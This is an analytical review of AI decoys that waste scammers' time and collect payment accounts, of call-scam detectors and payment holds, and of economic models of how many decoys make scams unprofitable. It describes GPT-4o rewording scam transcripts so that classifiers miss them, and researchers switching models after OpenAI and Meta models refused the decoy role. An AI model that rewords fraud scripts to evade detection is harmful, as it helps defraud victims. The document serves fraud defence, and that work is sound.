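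Reviewers who could edit the drafts reportedly accepted 69% of them without changes, but the paper's breakdown of edits by size implies only about 42%. Both figures reflect reviewers' opinions, and scammers may judge the drafts differently. The decoys often asked for bank details in the same words, which scammers could learn to recognise.

Siadati works for Cybera Global, which probably ran the decoys, although the paper does not name the operator. The authors received the messages under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders cannot count the disclosures again and settle the conflicts. The paper counts conversations rather than distinct accounts, so several scammers may have named the same account.

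### CHATTERBOX, a decoy with a social life

The email decoys wrote to people who had already sent a scam message. CHATTERBOX, built by Spokoyny and colleagues, waits for scammers to approach it on social media. This suits romance-baiting, where scammers expect to choose their targets.

CHATTERBOX has 37 personas, aged from their thirties to their seventies. The researchers combined common names with large American cities so that no persona would match a real person. A language model supplied jobs, families and hobbies. To make selfies, the researchers blanked out the face in a real snapshot and had an image generator fill in an artificial one. A second generator then produced the same face in other poses.

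Each persona has accounts on Truth Social and Bluesky. The software likes and reposts popular content to make the accounts visible, and follows back anyone who follows them, but never sends the first message. When a scammer suggests another app, the decoy asks which apps the scammer uses, then insists on WhatsApp and makes excuses for not using the others. This reveals more of the scammer's accounts.

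The 37 personas share eight WhatsApp accounts, grouped by first name. The decoy asks for the scammer's number and messages it first, so the software can connect the new chat to the old one. If a scammer is already talking to one "Alex" on WhatsApp, a second persona called Alex can't move its conversation with that scammer there.

The decoy poses as a beginner who wants to make money but struggles with payment apps. If it pretends that one payment method has failed, the scammer may offer another. The decoy refuses gift cards because bank and cryptocurrency transfers are easier to trace.

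A reviewer decides which incoming messages look like scams and selects the opening reply. People approve the first ten exchanges with each contact, and later check the conversation after every ten messages from the scammer. They also approve each selfie and each move to WhatsApp. These checks are meant to protect strangers who are only looking for company. In their ethics statement, the researchers judge the risk to scammers to be minimal, but they don't consider that bosses might punish a trafficked operator for weeks of unproductive chat.

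### The conversation with "Jason"

The persona Jason's 28-day pilot exchange with a supposed Ukrainian beautician used most of these features. She sent a selfie early on and he complimented it. After they moved to WhatsApp, she asked for photographs of him, and he sent one of the artificial selfies. When he said he tried to be in bed by 23:00, she replied that she went to bed around 23:30. Spokoyny and colleagues interpret this as her deliberately mirroring his routine.

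When the scammer turned to Bitcoin and mentioned her family's expertise, Jason asked questions, claimed to own a little over $300 in bitcoin, and said he was worried that he wouldn't be able to follow her instructions. She did not press him to install the trading app until he had confirmed that he owned an iPhone 12. When the researchers ended the conversation, she wrote that she was very worried about him.

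The decoy occupied a scammer for four weeks and identified a fraudulent app, but it did not obtain a payment account. In scams that use a fake platform, victims often learn where to send money from the platform or its "customer support", so a decoy that will not install the app may not get that information.

### What CHATTERBOX collected

Over seven weeks in July and August 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted the personas, and the decoys conversed with 568 of them. Spokoyny and colleagues analysed only conversations with at least ten turns. These averaged 44 messages and 7.8 days, and the longest had 487 messages over 46 days. Scammers sent about twice as many messages as the decoys.

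Some of these scams were romance-baiting. In others, scammers posed as Elon Musk, announced a prize, or asked for help for a daughter who was supposedly in trouble. The researchers don't say how many conversations were of each kind.

Scammers asked to change platform in 63% of the conversations, and about a third of the conversations moved to WhatsApp. Those that moved had a median length of 55 or 73 messages, depending on where they began, compared with about 20 for the rest. Scammers who change apps are probably more committed, so the move itself may not explain the difference.

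In the longer conversations that Spokoyny and colleagues analysed, scammers gave a cryptocurrency address in 2.9%, a Cash App account in 3.7%, and an email address, usually for a service such as Zelle or PayPal, in 4.4%. Some also sent payment codes as images. The researchers don't give a combined disclosure rate for payment accounts, but their broadest measure, which includes links and other operational details, is 16.9%, so the rate is between about 4% and 17%.

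That is lower than the 32% of answered conversations in the email deployment, but the two systems faced different scams. Scammers who answer an email about a supposed inheritance usually want money soon. In CHATTERBOX's conversations, cryptocurrency addresses and Cash App accounts appeared after a median of 70 messages or more, and some scammers may not have reached that point by the end of the seven weeks.

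The transcripts also contain direct evidence of scammers using AI. Of the 13 audio files they sent, four were artificial recordings of Musk's voice. Another scammer sent a message in Chinese, apparently meant for a language model, asking it to improve a sentence about sincere communication.

Scammers often tested whether the persona was real. They asked for a selfie in 20% of conversations, but the decoy sent one in only 9%, mainly because it could not send pictures outside WhatsApp. It also could not make voice or video calls, produce a screenshot, or chat in any language other than English. Some Nigerian scammers used "alaye", a code word that helps them recognise each other and avoid wasting time. The decoy replied by asking what it meant.

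In early experiments, models from OpenAI and Meta refused to play parts of the role or wrote unnaturally long messages, and some scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI. The researchers switched to Chinese models, first DeepSeek-V3 and later Kimi K2. They also had to tell the model the persona's local time, because it had been wishing people good morning in the evening. The language model cost $72.61 for a month, excluding the phones and the reviewers' time.

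### Job scams, paid video chats and an invented woman in Ohio

*Anansi* describes a decoy that went further into the payment process. From April 2025 to January 2026, Pitumpe and Rahmati's system contacted 7,028 phone numbers and Telegram accounts linked to job scams, in which victims complete small online tasks and must then pay to withdraw their "earnings". Of these, 1,901 replied. The system registered on the scammers' websites as a victim would, then asked customer support where to send a deposit. People still had to start some of these steps.

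This produced 354 different cryptocurrency wallets, or about one for every 20 contacts approached. By the end of the study, the wallets had received $12.3 million. Pitumpe and Rahmati treat this as victims' losses, after removing apparent refunds and transfers between the wallets. Blockchain records show payments but not the reasons for them, so the total could include other money.

In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a decoy on people who advertised paid sexual video chats on Telegram, a trade that overlaps with blackmail and fraud. The decoy wrote to 53 sellers, and a person reviewed every message. Fifteen never answered, eight broke off early, and 30 (57% of those approached and 79% of those who answered) named at least one way to pay. Sellers expect a customer to ask for payment details, so the decoy did not need to spend weeks building trust. About 42% of the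 payment details were inside images, which a text-only decoy would have missed.

*Honeypot LLM* (Eder, 2025) used GPT-4o to play an elderly woman from a small town in Ohio. The anti-scam company Gogolook funded the work. Between October 2024 and February 2025, the decoy collected 903 conversations, of which 535 had more than two messages. Scammers usually left when they discovered that the decoy's bank details were wrong, or when they grew impatient for a payment or form it could not supply.

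Almost all of these conversations took place by email, where the decoy wrote first. Only 35 scammers approached the female persona on Instagram in about five months, while CHATTERBOX's 37 personas attracted thousands in seven weeks. The platforms differ, but a single persona that waits to be contacted may attract few scammers.

| Study | First message from | Approached or engaged | Answered the decoy | Payment details |
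|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Send to which account?* | Decoy | 2,638 | 1,285 to 1,468 | 466 conversations |
| Spokoyny and colleagues | Scammer | 568 | – | About 4% to 17% of longer conversations |
| *Anansi* | Decoy | 7,028 | 1,901 | 354 different wallets |
| Yao and colleagues | Decoy | 53 | 38 | 30 sellers |

### Conversations as data

Decoys also produce transcripts, which developers can use to train software that recognises scams. Chen and colleagues released 658 older conversations between scammers and human scam-baiters, with more than 37,000 messages. Eder used them to test whether such data goes out of date. Simple detectors trained on the old conversations found at most 61% of the scams in his new collection, while those trained on the new conversations found up to 91% of the old scams. Age may not be the only reason for the difference, since human scam-baiters provoke scammers into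 unusual exchanges.

Real romance scams are harder to collect because they are long and private. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes LoveFraud02, which has only 83 conversations but nearly 52,000 messages. The paper also introduces a more varied collection of 128 scam conversations, 110 of them real, and 150 harmless ones.

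Victims' reports cover far more cases but in less detail. *PreScam* (2026) contains 11,573 scams reconstructed with a language model from reports to the Better Business Bureau. A victim's summary can preserve the order of events but can't replace the original messages.

Developers can also have models invent conversations, but these need careful checking, because software trained on mislabeled conversations would learn the errors. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026) reports generating 3,201 dialogues and changing the labels on 1,594 of them, almost half, after an audit.

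### After a scammer names an account

The company behind the email deployment passed its findings to legal authorities and financial institutions, including through FS-ISAC, a network financial firms use to share information about threats. Siadati and colleagues don't report how many accounts the banks froze, how long that took or how much money it saved. The studies of CHATTERBOX and Anansi also don't report whether anyone shut down the accounts and wallets they found.

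The best available evidence on how banks respond to reports comes from the volunteer scam-baiters interviewed for *Beyond the Prank*. They said that banks can act quickly by freezing an account or stopping a transaction. One volunteer sends details straight to contacts in banks' anti-money-laundering departments. Another rang a bank with a scammer's account details and was told, "I don't know what to do with this." A third said that the police need warrants and subpoenas to force a bank to act, which can take weeks or months. The interviews show that banks respond unevenly, but they can't establish how often a report leads to an account being closed.

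Banks also have reasons to be careful with account numbers that decoys collect. The account may belong to someone whose identity the scammers stole, and a scammer who suspects a decoy could give a stranger's account number to cause trouble. A full transcript gives the bank more information than the number alone, but the bank still has to check the account's transactions.

The delay in freezing an account matters because scammers may use it only briefly. Suppose a mule account receives $5,000 a day and the scammers abandon it after ten days. If a decoy obtains the account number on day four and the bank freezes the account at the end of day five, the freeze could block $25,000. If the bank waits three weeks for a court order, the freeze would block nothing. Even a quick freeze protects victims only if the scammers have no other account ready.

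Some scammers apparently have more than one mule account, and a volunteer claimed to have collected about 73 from a single scammer. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* assumes that these accounts are expensive to replace. Replacing one probably costs something, since someone has to open each account, but the field studies give no prices, so the amount is unknown.

Cryptocurrency addresses are much easier to replace, because software can generate a new one in moments. When Pitumpe and Rahmati repeatedly asked one scammer for an address, they received a different one each time. The scammer said each was valid for 30 minutes. Reporting such an address may achieve little unless investigators can trace the money to an exchange able to freeze it.

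Other scammers in the same study kept their wallets much longer. Half of the Ethereum wallets had at least 34 transactions, and the busiest had 5,090 and received more than $2 million. Several scammers also gave out the same addresses. Blocking payments to such a long-used wallet could protect many people, but blocking an address that lasts only 30 minutes would usually come too late.

Decoys can also find websites that other defences have missed. VirusTotal, which combines many security checks, flagged only 30% of the 135 scam sites that Anansi found, and Google Safe Browsing flagged 16%. Nobody has published a similar comparison for the bank accounts, so it is unclear how many the banks already knew about.

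To measure the benefit, a bank would need to record whether it already knew about each account, when it acted on the report, and how much money it stopped. It would also need to check whether the scammers' other accounts received more money afterwards. For cryptocurrency, researchers could do part of this without a bank's help, because anyone can see on the blockchain whether a wallet keeps receiving money after a report. Pitumpe and Rahmati had the transaction records for such a test but published only each wallet's totals.

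## Call warnings, blocking and payment checks

A phone company or bank that pays for decoys could spend the same money on warning customers during a call, blocking scammers' numbers or holding suspicious payments. Warnings depend on recognising a scam from what the caller says, which scammers can change. Blocking and payment holds are based on the phone number or the transfer instead. South Korea tightened both, and its losses to phone scams fell by more than half in 2026.

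### How a phone warns its owner

The South Korean phone company KT developed software that transcribes calls in real time and uses a small language model to look for statements typical of financial fraud, according to Mobile World Live's *KT trials voice phishing detection*. Google has a similar feature. If a caller demands gift cards to complete a delivery, for example, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and displays a warning during the call, according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*.

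The analysis runs on the phone. Google's *Use Scam Detection* says the phone neither stores the conversation nor sends it anywhere. This protects privacy, but it requires a model small enough to run on a phone.

Samsung turns on its call warnings by default on recent Galaxy phones (Kim, 2026, *Samsung Electronics, 3 mobile carriers detect voice phishing in real time*). Google's warnings stay off until the phone's owner turns them on, and they never run during calls with saved contacts, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*. People who have never thought about phone scams are unlikely to look for the setting. By December 2026, Google's warnings worked on eligible Pixel phones in 15 markets and on some Samsung phones in four countries (Sharma, 2026, *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates*).

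Google's newest Pixel phones in the United States can also question unknown callers before the owner picks up. A language model generates follow-up questions if the caller is vague, and the owner reads a live transcript. This resembles a decoy, but it is designed to end a scam call early instead of prolonging it.

### An early test on call transcripts

In *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave five language models transcripts of Chinese phone calls one turn at a time. After each turn, each model had to label the call as fraud or safe. Some transcripts came from recordings on public video sites. Others were artificial, and their harmless calls deliberately included words that often appear in scams.

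On the real recordings, every model caught at least 98% of the scams, and at least 94% of the calls it flagged were scams. The artificial calls were harder to classify. The table shows recall (the share of scams a model caught) and precision (the share of flagged calls that were scams). Shen and colleagues also tested a version in which the model could answer "uncertain" and wait for more of the conversation.

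| Model | Precision, fraud or safe only | Precision with "uncertain" | Recall, fraud or safe only | Recall with "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77% | 80% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 77% | 100% | 98% |
| GLM4 | 70% | 83% | 100% | 98% |
| Doubao | 94% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| ERNIE | 70% | 85% | 100% | 94% |

About half of the artificial calls were scams, so a precision of 70% means that GLM4 and ERNIE raised false alarms in roughly 41% of the harmless calls. Letting the models wait reduced their false alarm rates to 19% and 16%, respectively.

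Waiting can prevent false alarms, but it also delays real warnings. In one harmless call about rebooking a flight, the detector raised an alarm at the fifteenth turn because the agent mentioned a payment. With the "uncertain" option, it correctly judged the call safe. But when a fake police officer called about credit card fraud, the same option delayed the alarm from the sixth turn to the tenth, by which time the caller was asking for ID card details. A four-turn delay may not matter in a fake bank call, where the demand for money comes late, but it could be too long to protect a password.

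The results are weak evidence of how well a phone would detect scams. Most of the models were far larger than those that run on phones, and people may be more likely to publish recordings of obvious scams. The newer detector in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) works directly from speech and can make useful predictions before a call ends. But its English test used scripted dialogues and synthetic voices, and didn't measure how soon the detector reacted once the fraud had begun. The paper recommends against letting such software block calls automatically.

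### Error rates in everyday use

KT has published more detail than most companies. It reported that its software was 90.3% accurate among 1,528 calls flagged in the service's first two months. Only 392 of them, about a quarter, came from numbers on a police blacklist or involved confirmed impersonation of police or prosecutors, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage*. KT multiplied those 392 calls by the average phone scam loss of 41 million won to estimate that it had prevented 16 billion won in losses, which assumes that all 392 callers would otherwise have succeeded.

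The software also flagged some ordinary calls about bills. Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* points out that KT did not say how often this happened. KT later reported that the software's accuracy had risen to 97.2% by the end of 2025 and that it had prevented 3,000 scams that year among 46.8 million calls. That is one prevented scam per 15,600 calls. If the software had wrongly flagged one call in 1,000, it would have given about 47,000 false warnings, or about 16 for every scam prevented. People may start to ignore the warnings if most of them are false.

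Other companies disclose even less. LG Uplus, another Korean phone company, reports 95% accuracy and about 5,500 detections a month, according to GSMA's *Real time On device Vishing Detection and Anti DeepVoice Protection* (2025). Google gives no accuracy figure for its call warnings and says only that they are "not 100% accurate". It reports that Android protects users from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month, but this total includes ordinary spam.

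The detector in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* wrongly flagged 5 of 76 harmless text conversations (6.6%) that began the way scams often do. Most of the errors involved people who kept chatting after a real wrong-number message. The paper calls 6.6% a realistic upper bound for everyday use, but with only 76 conversations, the true rate could be as high as 14.5%.

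A correct warning helps only if the person acts on it. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a Korean study, compared kinds of warning in simulated scam calls. People stayed most suspicious when the software predicted what the caller would say next, which let them see the prediction come true. But the researchers had told everyone in advance that the call might be a scam, so they were already suspicious. A real victim may believe the caller and dismiss the warning, particularly if the caller has told them to expect one.

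Call warnings also do little against romance-baiting, which takes place mostly in chat. Google's software for its Messages app looks for the gradual manipulation typical of these scams, but operators soon move their victims to other apps. According to *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026*, Google is adding scam detection for notifications from chat apps for people who turn on Android 17's strictest security setting. This could cover some of the chats that the Messages software misses.

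### Scam transcripts reworded by language models

*Talking Like a Phisher* (Li, Manickam and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could reword phone scams so that software no longer recognised them. The researchers trained ten classifiers, simple programs that sort transcripts by the words they contain, on real Korean scam calls and everyday conversations. The classifiers averaged 97.66% accuracy on the original transcripts. After GPT-4o reworded all 609 scam transcripts, the average fell to 81.35%.

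The weakest classifier lost 30.96 percentage points and caught 64.5% of the reworded scams, while the most robust lost 2.88 points and caught 95.9%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the original test included harmless conversations and the second contained only scams. The true drop could also be larger, since the classifiers had seen the original versions of many of these scams during training.

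Li and colleagues used BERTScore to measure how much of the original meaning survived. It compares the meanings of words in context and gives identical texts a score of 1. GPT-4o's versions scored between 0.72 and 0.75. In a smaller test, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 reduced average accuracy twice as much as GPT-4o did, but its BERTScores ranged from 0.45 to 0.85 and its versions were often off topic. Some of its success therefore came from producing text that had lost much of the scam's content.

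A score of 0.75 does not show that a reworded scam would still persuade anyone. In the paper's example, GPT-4o turned statements about a fraud investigation into vague remarks about accounts and friends' experiences, which might puzzle a victim. The study did not test the reworded scams on people. It also did not test language models as detectors, and these may cope better with unfamiliar wording. Still, rewording a transcript took about nine seconds and cost less than a cent, so a company that never updates its detector after training it can't count on the original accuracy.

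### Checking who is calling

Scammers often spoof a bank's number, making it appear on the victim's screen. Google and several banks, starting with Revolut, Itaú and Nubank, have introduced a check that requires no judgement about the conversation. When a call seems to come from a participating bank, the phone uses the bank's app to confirm whether the bank is really calling, and ends the call if it isn't. Banks can also list numbers that they never use for outgoing calls.

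A similar check covers friends and relatives. Google explains that its phone app can flag a call that falsely appears to come from a saved contact, if both people use the app. The software checks the call's origin, so the quality of a cloned voice makes no difference. This is a better approach than asking people to listen for artificial speech, which they do badly. Sharma reports that the feature flagged more than a million suspected fake calls between June and December 2026, though Google doesn't say how many were real impersonations.

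The check on bank calls works only if the customer has the bank's app installed and is signed in. Neither check catches a scammer who calls from an unfamiliar number and claims to be from the fraud department, or to be a grandson using a police station's phone, because the scammer is not spoofing a number that the phone can check.

During calls with unknown numbers, Android also stops people from disabling its protection against harmful apps or giving an app the accessibility permission, which lets the app read and control the screen. In December 2026, Google extended these restrictions to the settings meant for software developers. The restrictions make it harder for a fake technician to take over a phone, even when the caller is convincing.

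### South Korea's fall in losses

Korean police recorded 7,940 phone scams from January to July 2026, down 46% from 14,707 a year earlier. Losses fell 53%, from 776.6 billion to 361.4 billion won, as the Korean news site 이데일리 reports in *AI로 의심 번호 거르고 변작기 단속했더니…피싱 피해 ‘절반’* (2026). The average loss per case fell about 14%. Police credit earlier blocking of suspicious numbers and a crackdown on devices that disguise where a call comes from.

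Other accounts of the decline credit different measures. *정부 '초국가범죄' 대응 1년···보이스피싱 피해액 57.5%↓* (이, 2026) attributes a 57.5% fall in losses from January to September to new powers to suspend suspicious accounts and recover criminal proceeds. A government review described in *보이스피싱 민관 대응 통했다…1년새 범죄 발생 40% 뚝* (한, 2026) attributes the decline partly to AI that detects suspicious calls and partly to closer cooperation between companies and agencies. South Korea introduced these measures within about a year of one another, so national totals don't show how much each contributed. Losses had also reached a record in 2025, so some of the fall may be a return to a more normal level.

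Even so, scammers took less than half as much money in 2026 as in 2025, although they could use better voice software. No decoy project has reported a comparable drop in a country's losses, but none has been large enough for such a drop to be visible.

### Holding a payment

A bank can check a payment without knowing what the caller said. One way is to confirm the payee's name, as Commonwealth Bank of Australia does with NameCheck. This works better against fake bank calls than against romance-baiting.

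Another method is to delay the payment. A delay works equally well whether a person or a machine made the call, because it acts on the transfer, not the conversation. A more persuasive voice may convince more people to pay, but it can't shorten the delay. In the meantime, the victim can calm down and ask a relative, or someone else may report the same account to the bank.

Automation makes it cheaper for scammers to wait out a payment hold. A human caller has to spend working time keeping a victim frightened until the next day, while a voice agent could call every few hours at very little cost. A short hold is also less effective against romance-baiting, because someone who has trusted a partner for two months will probably still trust them the next day.

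Holding a payment before it leaves matters because stolen money is difficult to recover. 최 (2026) reports in *보이스피싱 피해 1.2조 역대 최대…"송금 전 차단 체계로 바꿔야"* that Korean institutions froze 102,307 accounts used for fraud in 2025, up from 57,990 in 2021. The share of stolen money returned to victims still fell from 35.9% to 26.3%, because scammers often moved it to other accounts or into cryptocurrency before the freeze. A research institute quoted in the article concludes that no response after the event can beat prevention. But freezing an account also stops later victims from paying into it, and the refund rate doesn't measure that benefit.

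Holds also make it more useful for decoys to find mule accounts. In the earlier example, a mule account received $5,000 a day, and freezing it at the end of the fifth day saved $25,000. If the victims' banks had also held each payment for three days, the payments from days three, four and five would not have arrived yet, and the freeze would have saved $40,000.

Banks also hold honest payments. Five large Korean banks flagged 1.11 million suspicious transactions in 2025, took temporary measures against 157,000 and confirmed 8,760 as fraud, according to The Korea Times' *Voice phishing cases detected by major banks double in 2025* (2026). If the banks acted on all the confirmed frauds, about one in 18 of their actions involved a confirmed fraud. Some of the others may have been unconfirmed scams, but many customers probably had to explain a legitimate transfer.

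이데일리's *보이스피싱 의심거래 55만건 탐지했지만…송금 제동은 12%뿐* (2026) reports that banks slowed only 12% of some 550,000 suspicious transactions, and that regulators think banks are too reluctant to act because they fear customer complaints.

### Making companies pay for losses

Reimbursement rules change that calculation. A bank that holds a payment risks a complaint and gains little unless it must refund victims, in which case each hold could save it money. Korean victims lost an average of 53.84 million won in 2025, so if one in every 18 held payments is a fraud, a hold would save such a bank about 3 million won on average. The true figure is lower because some victims send their money in several transfers, but it could still exceed the cost of phoning the customer.

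According to *Banks face full liability for voice phishing compensation* (Park, 2026), South Korean regulators took a step in July 2026 towards requiring banks to compensate victims even when the bank was not at fault. Britain already requires reimbursement for many payments, but customers there still lost more than half a billion pounds to authorised fraud in 2025, the rule's first full year.

Reimbursement moves the loss from the victim to the bank, but the scammer keeps the money unless the bank also stops more payments. A high refund rate is therefore evidence that victims are better protected, not that scams have become less profitable. Guaranteed refunds might also make some customers less careful, or lead a few to falsely claim they were scammed.

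If only banks pay, phone companies have less reason to stop the calls that lead to the transfers. Banks and phone companies can still cooperate to some extent without a shared liability rule. KT arranged to send its call warnings to the online lender K-Bank from April 2025, so that the bank could suspend withdrawals when a customer received a suspected scam call. The suspension could block the transfer even if the victim ignored the warning on the phone.

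## Models of the contest between scammers and decoys

A scammer loses a few seconds when a call is blocked. The scammer should lose more to a decoy, because they have to talk to it and may reveal an account. Economic models can estimate how many decoys would make a scam unprofitable, and whether that number changes when scammers also use software to talk.

### Why scammers filter early

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats the choice of targets as a sorting problem. Only some people would pay if a scammer approached them. Each of them brings a net gain of G, and each approach to anyone else costs C. If the scammer can't tell them apart, approaching everyone is profitable only when

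share of people who would pay > C / (G + C)

If one person in 100 would pay, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

Most scammers can earn more by being selective than by approaching everyone, because they can see signs of who is likely to pay. In one of Herley's examples, a success brings in nine times what a failure costs, and the signs are fairly reliable. If 10% of people would pay, the scammer profits most by approaching 82% of those who would. If only 1% would pay, the figure drops to 34%, because reaching more of them would mean wasting time on too many people who would not pay. A tenfold fall in potential victims therefore reduces actual victims about 24-fold.

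Herley's "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" explains why scammers use an absurd story. Their emails cost almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a correspondence that takes work. The absurd story puts off people who would otherwise have become suspicious later, after the scammer had spent hours on them.

Herley suggests exploiting this weakness by adding false victims. He calculates that if real victims are already very rare, a tenfold fall in their density can reduce the number the scammer finds a thousandfold. Decoys that looked like average members of the public would have to outnumber the whole population nine to one to cause that tenfold fall, but far fewer would be needed if they looked like good prospects. In the 1% example, a scammer facing 10,000 people would approach 34 who pay and about 129 who don't, for a profit of 177 times C. Adding 177 decoys that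 pass the filter, which would make up about half of the scammer's contacts, would wipe out the profit unless the scammer found a way to screen them out.

The argument depends on failures costing the scammer money. Herley notes that if C is zero, a scammer makes money as long as anyone pays. Automated email is already close to that point. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) puts the cost of a fully automated phishing email at about five cents and the payoff of a success at $136, so a scammer would break even with one success in 2,700 emails. A phone conversation costs more than an email, but voice agents have reduced that cost too.

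### What a wasted minute costs

Suppose a call centre pays 20 cents for each minute an operator talks, the upper end of the estimate by Sahin and colleagues. Real people stay on the line for five minutes on average, and one in 100 pays $500. Each real contact then brings in $5 on average and costs $1, which leaves $4. A decoy that stays for ten minutes brings in nothing and costs $2. If ρ is the decoy share, meaning the fraction of contacts that are decoys, the average profit per contact is

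(1 − ρ) × $4 − ρ × $2

The profit reaches zero when two thirds of the contacts are decoys.

A voice agent is now much cheaper than a human operator. The price calculator of LiveKit, which hosts voice agents, gives about 4.8 cents a minute with a phone line, or $2.87 an hour. The language model accounts for 3% of that. xAI's *Speech to Speech* service costs 8 cents a minute. OpenAI gives 5 cents a minute as an example rate for GPT-Live, excluding the cost of any other model that GPT-Live consults. The voice agent that Figueiredo and colleagues built in 2024 cost almost $13 an hour.

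If a voice agent costs 5 cents a minute and persuades as many people as the operator does, the scammer nets $4.75 from a real contact and loses 50 cents on a ten-minute decoy. The table shows what share of contacts would have to be decoys for each scam to stop making money.

| Time the decoy holds the caller | Operator at 20 cents a minute | Voice agent at 5 cents a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 42 seconds | 97% | 99% |
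| 10 minutes | 67% | 90% |
| 60 minutes | 25% | 61% |

The first row uses the average length of a diverted call on the Australian network TPG. At that length, either kind of caller would lose money only if almost every contact were a decoy.

These figures include only what the scammer pays for the minutes. An operator talking to a decoy also loses time that could be spent on a real person. In ten hours of talking, the operator in the example could speak to 120 real people and make $480. If 30% of contacts were ten-minute decoys, the operator would reach only 65 real people and make $203, a fall of 58%. A scammer with voice agents could run extra copies to handle 51 decoy calls and still reach all 120 people. The cost of those calls would reduce the profit from $570 to $544, a fall of less than 5%.

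Leaked records from scam call centres suggest that the takings a scammer misses while talking to a decoy matter more than the wages for that time. Transparency International Georgia's *Georgian Dream and Scam Call Centers in Georgia* describes a network that took $35.3 million in three years and set one team of seven a target of $420,000 for a month. If each of the seven worked 200 hours that month, the target was $300 an hour. Actual takings were probably lower. Finance Magnates reports that a Georgian operation covered by the same investigation had about 85 employees. If it was the same network and its employees also worked 200 hours a month, it took in about $58 per employee-hour. OCCRP, the network of investigative journalists that led the reporting, found that the best performers could earn more than $20,000 a month.

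Automation doesn't reduce the price scammers pay for contact details, which is lost when a contact fails. The Irish Times' *Irish people among international scammers' most sought-after targets* (2025) reports that scam call centres paid up to €1,200 for the details of one potential Irish victim. Even at one dollar to the euro, that would pay for more than 400 hours of a voice agent's time. Qurium's *Scam Empire FAQ* reports that two groups of call centres took at least $275 million from at least 32,000 people, or roughly $8,600 per person. At that average, about one in seven contacts bought for €1,200 would have to pay the scammers just to cover the purchase price. If half the contacts were decoys, two in seven of the real people would have to pay.

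These call centres receive the details of people who click on fraudulent advertisements, so a decoy that responds to one could cost the scammer money before any conversation begins. But €1,200 is the highest price in the leaked documents, and buyers might refuse to pay for contacts that turn out to be false.

### A game in which the scammer has to guess

In practice, scammers keep judging a person as the conversation goes on, whereas in Herley's model they decide only once whether to approach someone. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, by Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, models this continuing judgement as a game between a scammer and a contact who may be a real victim or a decoy. The scammer knows how common decoys are but not which contacts are decoys. The decoy chooses its moves to keep the scammer talking and obtain an account, while the real victim follows a fixed pattern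 of behaviour.

The conversation has to go through trust-building, a false story and a payment request before the scammer discloses an account. The more the scammer believes the contact is a real victim, the more likely the conversation is to advance. It can break down if the scammer becomes suspicious at the disclosure stage, and the scammer can also leave at any point.

After each turn, the scammer sees a Green, Yellow or Red signal. Green is typical of a real victim, Yellow is ambiguous and Red is suspicious. These stand in for everything a scammer might notice, such as an oddly eager question. The scammer then updates the belief using Bayes' rule, which weighs how likely each type of contact was to produce the signal. In the baseline, 30% of contacts are decoys, so the scammer starts out 70% confident that the contact is real. A real victim produces a Red signal 5% of the time and a decoy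 30% of the time. After a Red signal, the scammer's confidence is

(0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.28

| Signal | Chance with a real victim | Chance with a decoy | Scammer's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 70% | 20% | 89% |
| Yellow | 25% | 50% | 54% |
| Red | 5% | 30% | 28% |

One Red signal reduces the scammer's confidence from 70% to 28%, and the chance of moving from trust-building to the next stage from 82% to 35%. Satyam and colleagues describe the signals as only weakly informative, but a Red signal is strong evidence. They chose the probabilities themselves rather than estimating them from real conversations.

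Pushing for account details raises the decoy's chance of obtaining the account at the disclosure stage from 30% to 85%. It also raises the chance of a Red signal from 30% to 52%, so the decoy has to balance the two.

Two further parameters, each ranging from 0 to 1, describe the scammer's skill at detecting decoys (γ) and the decoy's skill at mimicking a real victim (β). At γ = 0, the signals in the table apply, so the scammer can already tell victims and decoys apart to some extent. Raising γ makes the signals more revealing, until at γ = 1 real victims produce only Green signals and decoys only Red ones. Raising β moves the decoy's signals towards those of a real victim, and at β = 1 they are identical.

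The payoffs are points, not money:

| Event | Scammer | Decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Each turn between scammer and decoy | −5 | +3 |
| Each turn between scammer and real victim | 0 | – |
| Real victim pays | +100 | – |
| Scammer leaves | −20 | 0 |
| Decoy obtains an account | 0 | +150 |

The program finds each side's best strategy against the other's current one by working backwards from the last possible turn. It adjusts both strategies gradually until neither side has much to gain by changing. It then simulates 2,000 conversations for each setting. The players choose moves such as "apply pressure" or "give excuse", and no language model writes any text.

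Satyam and colleagues set the penalties for taking a turn and for leaving so that the results would roughly resemble those of the email deployment in *Send to which account?*. They took the probability that a contact responds at all from the same data and assumed almost all the other values. The penalty for leaving is hard to justify, because a real scammer can hang up without penalty. The scammer also loses no points when a decoy obtains an account, so within a conversation it screens for decoys to avoid wasting turns, not to protect accounts.

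### How many decoys make scamming unprofitable

Satyam and colleagues varied the decoy share from 5% to 80%. The scammer's average payoff fell steadily and turned negative between 55% and 60%. Herley's formula gives a similar threshold. In the baseline, the scammer gains an average of 52.92 points from a conversation with a real victim and loses an average of 32.33 from one with a decoy. If those averages stayed fixed, the scammer would break even at a decoy share of 62%. The threshold in the full game is slightly lower, probably because a more suspicious scammer leaves more conversations and incurs the penalty each time.

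Decoys collect the most accounts when they make up about 45% of contacts. At that share they obtain roughly 81 accounts per 1,000 contacts, compared with 39 at a share of 10%. Each decoy has a better chance of success when decoys are rare, because the scammer is more trusting. The share of decoy conversations that yield an account falls from 39.4% when 5% of contacts are decoys to 3.5% when 80% are, because the scammer then abandons more than three quarters of all conversations. A bank that wants account numbers would therefore prefer fewer decoys than a government that wants to drive scammers out of business.

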